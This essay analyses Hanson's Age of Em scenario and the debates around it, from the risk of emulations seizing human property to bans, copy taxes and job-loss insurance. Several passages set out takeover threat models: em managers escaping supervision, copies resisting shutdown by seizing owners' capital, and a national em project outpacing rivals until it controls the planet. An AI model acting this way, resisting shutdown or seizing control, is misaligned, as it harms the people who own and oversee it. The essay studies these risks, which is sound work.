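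The calculation also assumes that the risk in each year is independent of the others, which could badly overstate the total risk. Suppose nine out of ten possible em societies would never seize human property, while the tenth has a 1% chance of doing so each subjective year. The average risk in the first year is still 0.1%, but the chance of no seizure over 2,000 years is about 90%. We don't know whether the risk is independent each year or depends on which kind of em society emerges, so neither 13.5% nor 90% is a forecast.

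In his Bet On It post *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan expects the risk to rise as ems develop a separate identity over a few of their own generations. Hanson thinks people identify more readily with their ancestors than with their descendants, so ems would sympathize more with biological humans than biological humans would with ems. But he concedes in his reply to Fuller that with enough change, ems could come to see biological humans more as we see animals. Restarting stored copies that remember human life might slow this change.

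### Docile slaves or workers who can bargain

Caplan doesn't expect ems to seize anything, because he doesn't expect them to be very human. In a later post on the dispute, he predicts that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves with little personality. He thinks most people would feel little sympathy for ems, so the law wouldn't protect them, and owners would copy docile people.

Caplan thinks that, apart from moral and legal barriers, the only reason employers don't use slaves is that it is hard to tell how much a worker can do. If quotas are too high, the employer ends up punishing people who are doing their best. With ems, an owner could threaten a few dozen copies with death, see what they achieve and hold all later copies to that standard. Caplan expects that biological humans would then be rich and safe, and he calls this a great outcome because he doubts that ems would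 be conscious.

Hanson answered that most people in history were not slaves, even when competition was strong. Threats of pain seem to help mainly with routine physical work, and he thinks the best comparison for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today. Caplan replied that the research on threats is about workers who can quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't, worked quickly and successfully in fear of execution.

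Hanson also pointed out on Overcoming Bias that, because the first scans are destructive, people would volunteer only if they expected decent treatment as ems. Otherwise the scanners would have to kill people against their will. Volunteers would therefore have some bargaining power before the scan, but they would still need someone to enforce the promises afterwards.

Supervision is a bigger problem for Caplan's view. In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey notes that if a human owner checked on workers once a day, ordinary ems would go three or four of their own years between checks. He compares them to sailors on the longest voyages a few centuries ago. Top managers, who would run even faster, might go millennia between checks. An owner who kept tight control would probably lose business to firms that gave ems more discretion, or to firms that ems started themselves.

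If Caplan is right, biological humans are safe from ems as long as selection for docility works, but if Hanson is right, their safety depends much more on whether ems think the existing legal order is worth keeping. McCluskey's objection makes Hanson's view more likely, at least for managers, who are the ems with the most opportunity to take over a firm.

### Obedience and the first emulation project

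Shulman argued in 2008 that obedient ems would be dangerous too. He imagined millions of copies of a programmer, Alice, who run on Google's servers and specialize in one programming language. When a new language replaces it, copies of Bob, who know the new one, offer to do the work for less. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware and know that Google will soon shut them down. Unless they accept this, they have every reason to join other threatened ems and take the owners' capital. But if ems are obedient enough to accept being shut down, someone could use equally obedient ems to take over the world.

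Hanson replied that people with ordinary personalities in poor cultures, most of them not totalitarian, have accepted starvation, slavery and the killing of the elderly. To prevent revolts, he suggested that owners could fit em bodies with devices that track and disable them, bring in new versions gradually, or train each clan for several jobs so that it would survive the loss of one. Other copies of Alice could own the hardware and carry out the evictions. Owners might even have to guarantee retirement at a slow, cheap speed, although Hanson expected cultures that avoided such guarantees to have an advantage.

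Shulman agreed that these methods might work, but thought a government could use them too. A national project could scan only loyal experts, test their copies exhaustively and regularly restore them from old backups so that their values didn't drift. These ems could then run military robots, watch the population and improve their own design, until the project controlled the planet.

In Overcoming Bias' *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman explains how the first project might get so far ahead. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the project can staff itself with copies and is limited mainly by hardware. He measures knowledge by s, the researcher-years already spent on improving the design, and writes h for the hardware and e for the number of researchers each unit of hardware can run. Knowledge grows at the rate ds/dt = h·e, where e depends on s. If e rises in proportion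 to s, growth is exponential, and ten times the hardware makes the growth rate ten times higher. If e rises more slowly than s, each doubling of knowledge takes longer than the last.

Hanson expected the slower case, with easy improvements first and harder ones later. He thought competition would be fierce and ideas would leak, so the leading nation might at most dominate the world as Britain once did. He also argued that a firm seeking profit would choose people to scan for their earning power, not their loyalty, and that copies of one person might fight, as even twins do. Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a firm in private hands.

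They also disagreed about whether self-interest would restrain the winner. Hanson thought it would, as it has usually restrained the rich and powerful. Shulman answered that conquerors have usually spared people because they could trade with or tax them. This reason disappears when people's labor is worth less than the cost of keeping them alive. Hanson said Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". He didn't give a number when Shulman asked how likely a secret government project with a six-month lead was to take over.

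Shulman's worry is most serious if scanning or cell models are the last technology to arrive. An early start would then be hard to overcome, as with the rival em cities, because monthly doubling produces a 64-fold increase in six months. Leaks might close the gap, but a rival would still have to find or build the hardware. *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) adds that competition could favor groups of related ems whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups would be better coordinated, and so more able to override human values.

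### How long ems would stay human-like

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who reviewed the book on his blog Slate Star Codex, doubts that ems would stay human-like for long. Hanson expects engineers to be able to make small changes to em minds, with effects like those of psychiatric drugs. Alexander thinks employers would use this to suppress sexual desire and keep workers permanently on something like Adderall. They might also control ems' reward centers so that an em would never want to think about anything except its task. He sees this as a step toward an "Ascended Economy", an idea he takes from the philosopher Nick Land, in which companies run by algorithms trade with each other and no longer involve people.

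Hanson replied in his Overcoming Bias post *Alexander on Age of Em* that many of these traits are useful at work. He argued that breaks make even well-motivated people more productive, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and that workers who attend only to their immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. He therefore doubted that thoughtless workers would be the most productive early in the em era, but he offered no assurances about the long term.

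This seems right for the first ems, because engineers wouldn't yet know which parts of a mind they could safely change. But kilo-ems working in a laboratory could find out quickly, so the early period could be short. Alexander still accepts that biological humans could live on their investments for a while, even in an economy of inhuman workers. Humans would then depend entirely on institutions for protection, since such workers might not care about retirement or old friends.

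Caplan also asked Hanson how good these futures would be. Econlib (2016) reports that, on a scale from 0 (the worst case) to 10 (the best), Hanson gave a 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI or ems and eventually die out naturally. He gave a 5 to reaching the em stage, and a 4.9 to reaching it if biological humans go extinct a year later.

Caplan was appalled that Hanson would treat imminent human extinction as a minor downside of progress. He said it would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that no number of ems could make up for it. Hanson answered that the loss, which he had put at 0.1, is a huge harm if the total value of the future universe is huge. But by his numbers, the extinction of biological humans would remove only one-thirtieth of the value the world gains by reaching the em stage.

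Hanson and Caplan disagree mostly about whether ems count morally. This doesn't change the odds of extinction, but Caplan thinks it explains why only about 2% of the book is about biological humans. Hanson says the coverage is short because very little happens to them during the em era. Caplan found this bizarre, since they would become fabulously rich and stop working almost overnight. He wanted to know how happy they would be and how many children they would have.

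## Policies proposed for the transition

Hanson describes what he thinks would happen if people did the least to avoid it. At the end of a talk on the book, he told listeners who disliked that outcome to change it. The most direct way would be to stop anyone from making ems, or to limit how many copies are made.

### Bans, limits and delays

Limiting the copying of ems would keep wages up. If the number of ems stayed small, biological humans could keep earning wages, and each em could own enough capital to be rich.

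Hanson doubts that anyone could enforce such a limit. If one country banned ems, another could allow them and soon outgrow it. In 1994 he added that even under a world government, people might make ems secretly and use cryptography to hide them. In the talk he said that governments would have to check what every computer was running, which he called "possible, but dangerous". Ems who succeeded despite a ban might also resent the humans who had opposed them.

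A ban might be easier to enforce at first than Hanson suggests. As long as an em needs hundreds of data center chips, inspectors could focus on large data centers, which use too much power to hide easily. But if the price of computing halves every two years, running an em would cost a hundredth as much after about 13 years, and inspectors would have to check much smaller machines. A ban might work for about a decade before it required the surveillance Hanson fears.

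Delay has risks too, because computers keep getting cheaper while scanning or cell modeling is held back. At the same rate of price decline, after a ten-year delay the same money would buy about 32 times as many ems on the first day. Hanson thinks a more sudden change would carry more risk of military and social instability. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also conclude that ems would probably be safer if they arrived sooner, because slower processors would make their impact more gradual. Neither argument would apply to a delay that also slowed computing.

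In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, asks whether people should make ems at all. He argues that ems would find a way to take all of biological humans' income, and that humans would then die out unless ems chose to support them. If ems weren't conscious, nobody would be left to enjoy anything. Ems might be easy to wipe out too, since a few big bombs could destroy the handful of cities where they lived.

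Baum sees a case for holding back neuroscience and brain imaging until people know whether they want ems. But he concedes that these fields also help with medicine, pollution monitoring and landmine detection, and that in the near term the benefits probably outweigh the risks.

Hanson's case against delay assumes that ems will come eventually, so it doesn't answer Baum. If a delay might lead to a decision never to make ems, the delay could be worth the risk of a more sudden transition. However, slowing neuroscience would also slow research on consciousness, and Baum would want to understand consciousness before deciding.

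### Encouraging ems to arrive before AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether to promote emulation so that it arrives before other kinds of advanced AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, ems might be safer because people understand human performance better, ems would inherit human values, and the change might be slower.

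Bostrom has doubts about each of these. People would know less about how modified ems behave. An emulation might be accurate enough to do a job but not to preserve the original's values, and human values are often not very nice. A slower change would give people more time to respond, but it would also make competition between several powers more likely, which Bostrom considers dangerous.

Bostrom also worries that emulation research would lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows methods from the brain without copying any particular person. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he wrote that neuromorphic AI would probably arrive before even a crude emulation. Even if ems came first, the world might face a second transition when AI arrived. Ems might manage it better than biological humans could, but humans would first have to survive the arrival of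 ems. Bostrom concludes that emulation probably makes the first transition safer, but that its overall effect is unclear.

He thinks promoting emulation makes more sense if ems and AI are likely to arrive at about the same time. AI is now so far ahead that extra money for emulation probably wouldn't change which arrives first, but it could still speed up AI.

### Taxing copies

Hanson wrote in 1994 that if voters demand action, politicians would do better to tax ems and their copies than to forbid them, and to give the revenue to people who would otherwise lose. Total wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax, but still faster than without ems. He admitted that politicians would have trouble identifying the losers and have often failed to find deals that benefit everyone.

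In a footnote, Hanson points out that such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, if each copy counts as a person. Suppose a clan has a million members who each earn $5,500 a year and cost $5,000 to run. The clan looks like an obvious target because it earns $5.5 billion in total. A 5% tax would raise $275 million, enough to pay $20,000 each to 13,750 biological humans. But each em would lose $275, more than half of the $500 it has left after paying for its hardware, while each of those humans would receive more than three times an em's wage.

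Over time, ems would probably bear less of the tax. Investors would stop paying for copies that couldn't cover both the tax and their running costs, and the smaller supply of workers would push up wages. The remaining ems would then take home about as much as before. Employers and the owners of land and machines would bear most of the tax, and many of those owners would be biological humans.

A land tax might avoid some of these problems. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argues that if labor and machines become cheap, most income will go to whoever owns things that factories can't make, mainly land. Taxing ems would reduce their number, whereas taxing land wouldn't reduce the amount of land.

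However, Hanson warns in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* on Overcoming Bias that a plan to tax some local people to support others can fail badly. If the em cities and their owners are all in one country, another country could have millions of people out of work and little that its government could tax.

### Spreading ownership before wages fall

Hanson would rather people own a share of the new economy before it arrives, and the simplest way to do that is to diversify. He told The World Transformed that everyone should prepare for a sudden fall in wages and a sudden rise in returns on capital and real estate.

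In 1994 he also suggested that people sell fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. For example, a worker who earns $60,000 a year could sell a tenth of her wages for the next 30 years. A buyer who wants a 5% annual return would pay about $92,000 if her wage stayed the same. She could put that money into a global fund, and if ems later took her job, the buyer would lose the remaining payments. But buyers would offer less once they expected ems, and they would worry that she might work less after selling.

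His other proposal is insurance that pays if robots take most jobs, which he calls "the most obviously helpful policy response" to the possibility of advanced AI. Someone puts a $100 share of a diversified fund into a trust and sells two claims on it. One pays the share if robots take most jobs by a set date, and the other pays it if they don't. If the chance that they will is 5%, a worker pays about $5 for the first claim and an investor pays about $95 for the second, ignoring interest and risk premiums. If robots haven't taken most jobs by that date, the investor has made about 5.3% on top of the fund's return, and the worker buys a new claim with a later date. The trust holds the share from the start, so no insurer has to find the money after a disaster.

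Hanson suggests that the claims pay out if labor force participation falls from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years. This is a poor trigger, because official statistics count people who are looking for work as part of the labor force. Millions of people could lose their jobs, keep looking, and get nothing. The share of adults with jobs would be a better measure. Even then, the claims would pay nothing if only half of all workers lost their jobs. Hanson answers that people who lose their jobs early could sell their claims, since a $5 claim would be worth about $50 if the chance of a payout rose to 50%.

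He would back the claims with global stocks, bonds and real estate. Long-term bonds seem a bad choice. If ems pushed interest rates up to 100% a year, a $100 bond that pays $4 a year for 30 years would be worth only about $4. Stocks and land would probably do better over time, but workers might have to sell them during a market panic. In Bayesian Investor's *Safety Net When AIs Take Our Jobs* (2025), Peter McCluskey expects a financial crisis soon after AIs and robots replace the typical job.

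The choice of assets also affects the price. If a fund share would be worth three times as much with the event as without it, the first claim would cost about $14 and pay about $273. Hanson hopes that everyone could learn how likely the event is by dividing the claim's price by the price of the whole share. Here that would give about 14%, although the true chance is 5%.

The natural buyers of the second claim are investors who think the event is unlikely, or who own so much that they can afford to lose the share. Workers would therefore get the best price before investors start to worry. But workers have been slow to worry too, and Hanson says he hasn't persuaded anyone he knows who fears AI to pursue the idea.

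Cost could also be an obstacle. Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% annual risk would cost about $300 a year. That buys a single payment of $30,000, which would last 18 months for someone who spends $20,000 a year. If the economy were already doubling every year, the payment could grow fast enough to last indefinitely. At today's growth rate, the same person would need about $430,000, which would cost $4,300 a year to insure, or 14% of the wage. One commenter thought each person would need $10 million. A reply points out that workers could build up their insurance slowly, but this doesn't help people who can't save. Hanson suggests that technology companies could buy claims for their employees, and cities or regions for their residents.

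Another commenter asked why machine owners would honor the claims if they had taken over the government. The reply was that capitalists tend to prefer enforcing property rights. That is probably true in general, but the investors who had just lost their shares would have a strong reason to lobby for canceling the claims.

### The same laws for ems and biological humans

Hanson wants ems to live and work among biological humans, and to borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions. He advises against banishing ems to places where they won't shock people, taxing them especially heavily, or treating them as property. His main reason is that separate groups are more likely to fight.

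He also thinks owners would gain little from slavery, because slaves are most valuable where wages are high. If an em earns $5,500 a year and costs $5,000 to run, owning it brings in at most $500. But the first ems would compete for jobs that pay human wages. At the same running cost, an em that earns $60,000 would bring its owner $55,000 a year. Owners would therefore have the most to gain from slavery just when legislators were first deciding what rights ems should have.

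Applying the same laws to everyone would also be hard, since existing laws assume that people can't be copied. For example, it's unclear whether the other copies should be punished when one commits a crime. Hanson suggested in 1994 that the law could hold all of them responsible, with fines where possible, and let them share the cost through insurance. Ems would also need much faster courts, with ems as judges, because a six-month court case would last 500 years for a kilo-em.

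Voting is even harder to arrange, because a clan could win elections by making copies if every em had a vote. In his chapter summaries, Hanson says that one vote per em would work badly, and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible but would require intrusive monitoring. If biological humans voted in the same speed-weighted system, eight million kilo-ems would have as much voting power as eight billion humans. Ems could then legally tax away human wealth. Denying ems the vote would prevent this but create the kind of excluded group that Hanson expects to revolt. Shared courts can protect retirees from theft, but they can protect them from new laws only if the constitution limits what an em majority can do.

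Integration could also break down within weeks if ems grow apart from biological humans as quickly as Caplan expects on Econlib.

### Speeding up cell models

Hanson also wants faster research on cell models, because the transition could take everyone by surprise if those models arrive last. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats cell modeling and scanning as largely independent problems, so researchers could make progress on one without waiting for the other. It also predicts that scanning a human brain will remain a large physical undertaking. People would probably notice such a project before it produced an em, which supports Hanson's proposal.

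But the proposal would give people more warning without making the transition much more equal, since scanning would probably then be the last step.

Eckersley and Sandberg lean toward nearly the opposite order. They think it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more people would then become ems at the start, though they hold this view less firmly. Researchers could get some of the benefits of both orders by publishing cell models as they went, so that no single project could surprise everyone with a finished set. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favor open research and free software if operators can keep the computers that run ems secure. If they can't, openness may make things worse. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole a single copy could turn it into millions of slaves.

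### Acting without a government

People can diversify their savings now, and in 1994 Hanson advised anyone who can't to save more. Donors can fund research on cell models. Companies could offer the insurance, but Hanson thinks regulations may prevent them from selling the claims to ordinary workers, so governments might have to change the rules first. Taxes, bans and legal rights for ems all require government action, and a limit on copying would require nearly all governments to cooperate.

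Hanson was still speaking about the em scenario in 2026, at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico, but several of his proposals don't depend on ems. He wrote in 1994 that people should diversify in the same way in case AI comes first, and that the argument against treating ems as property also applies to AIs capable of wanting to revolt. The insurance would pay out whatever kind of machine took the jobs. Economists who don't expect ems also have reason to consider insurance. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan works out the costs of a plan to protect workers from disruption by AI.
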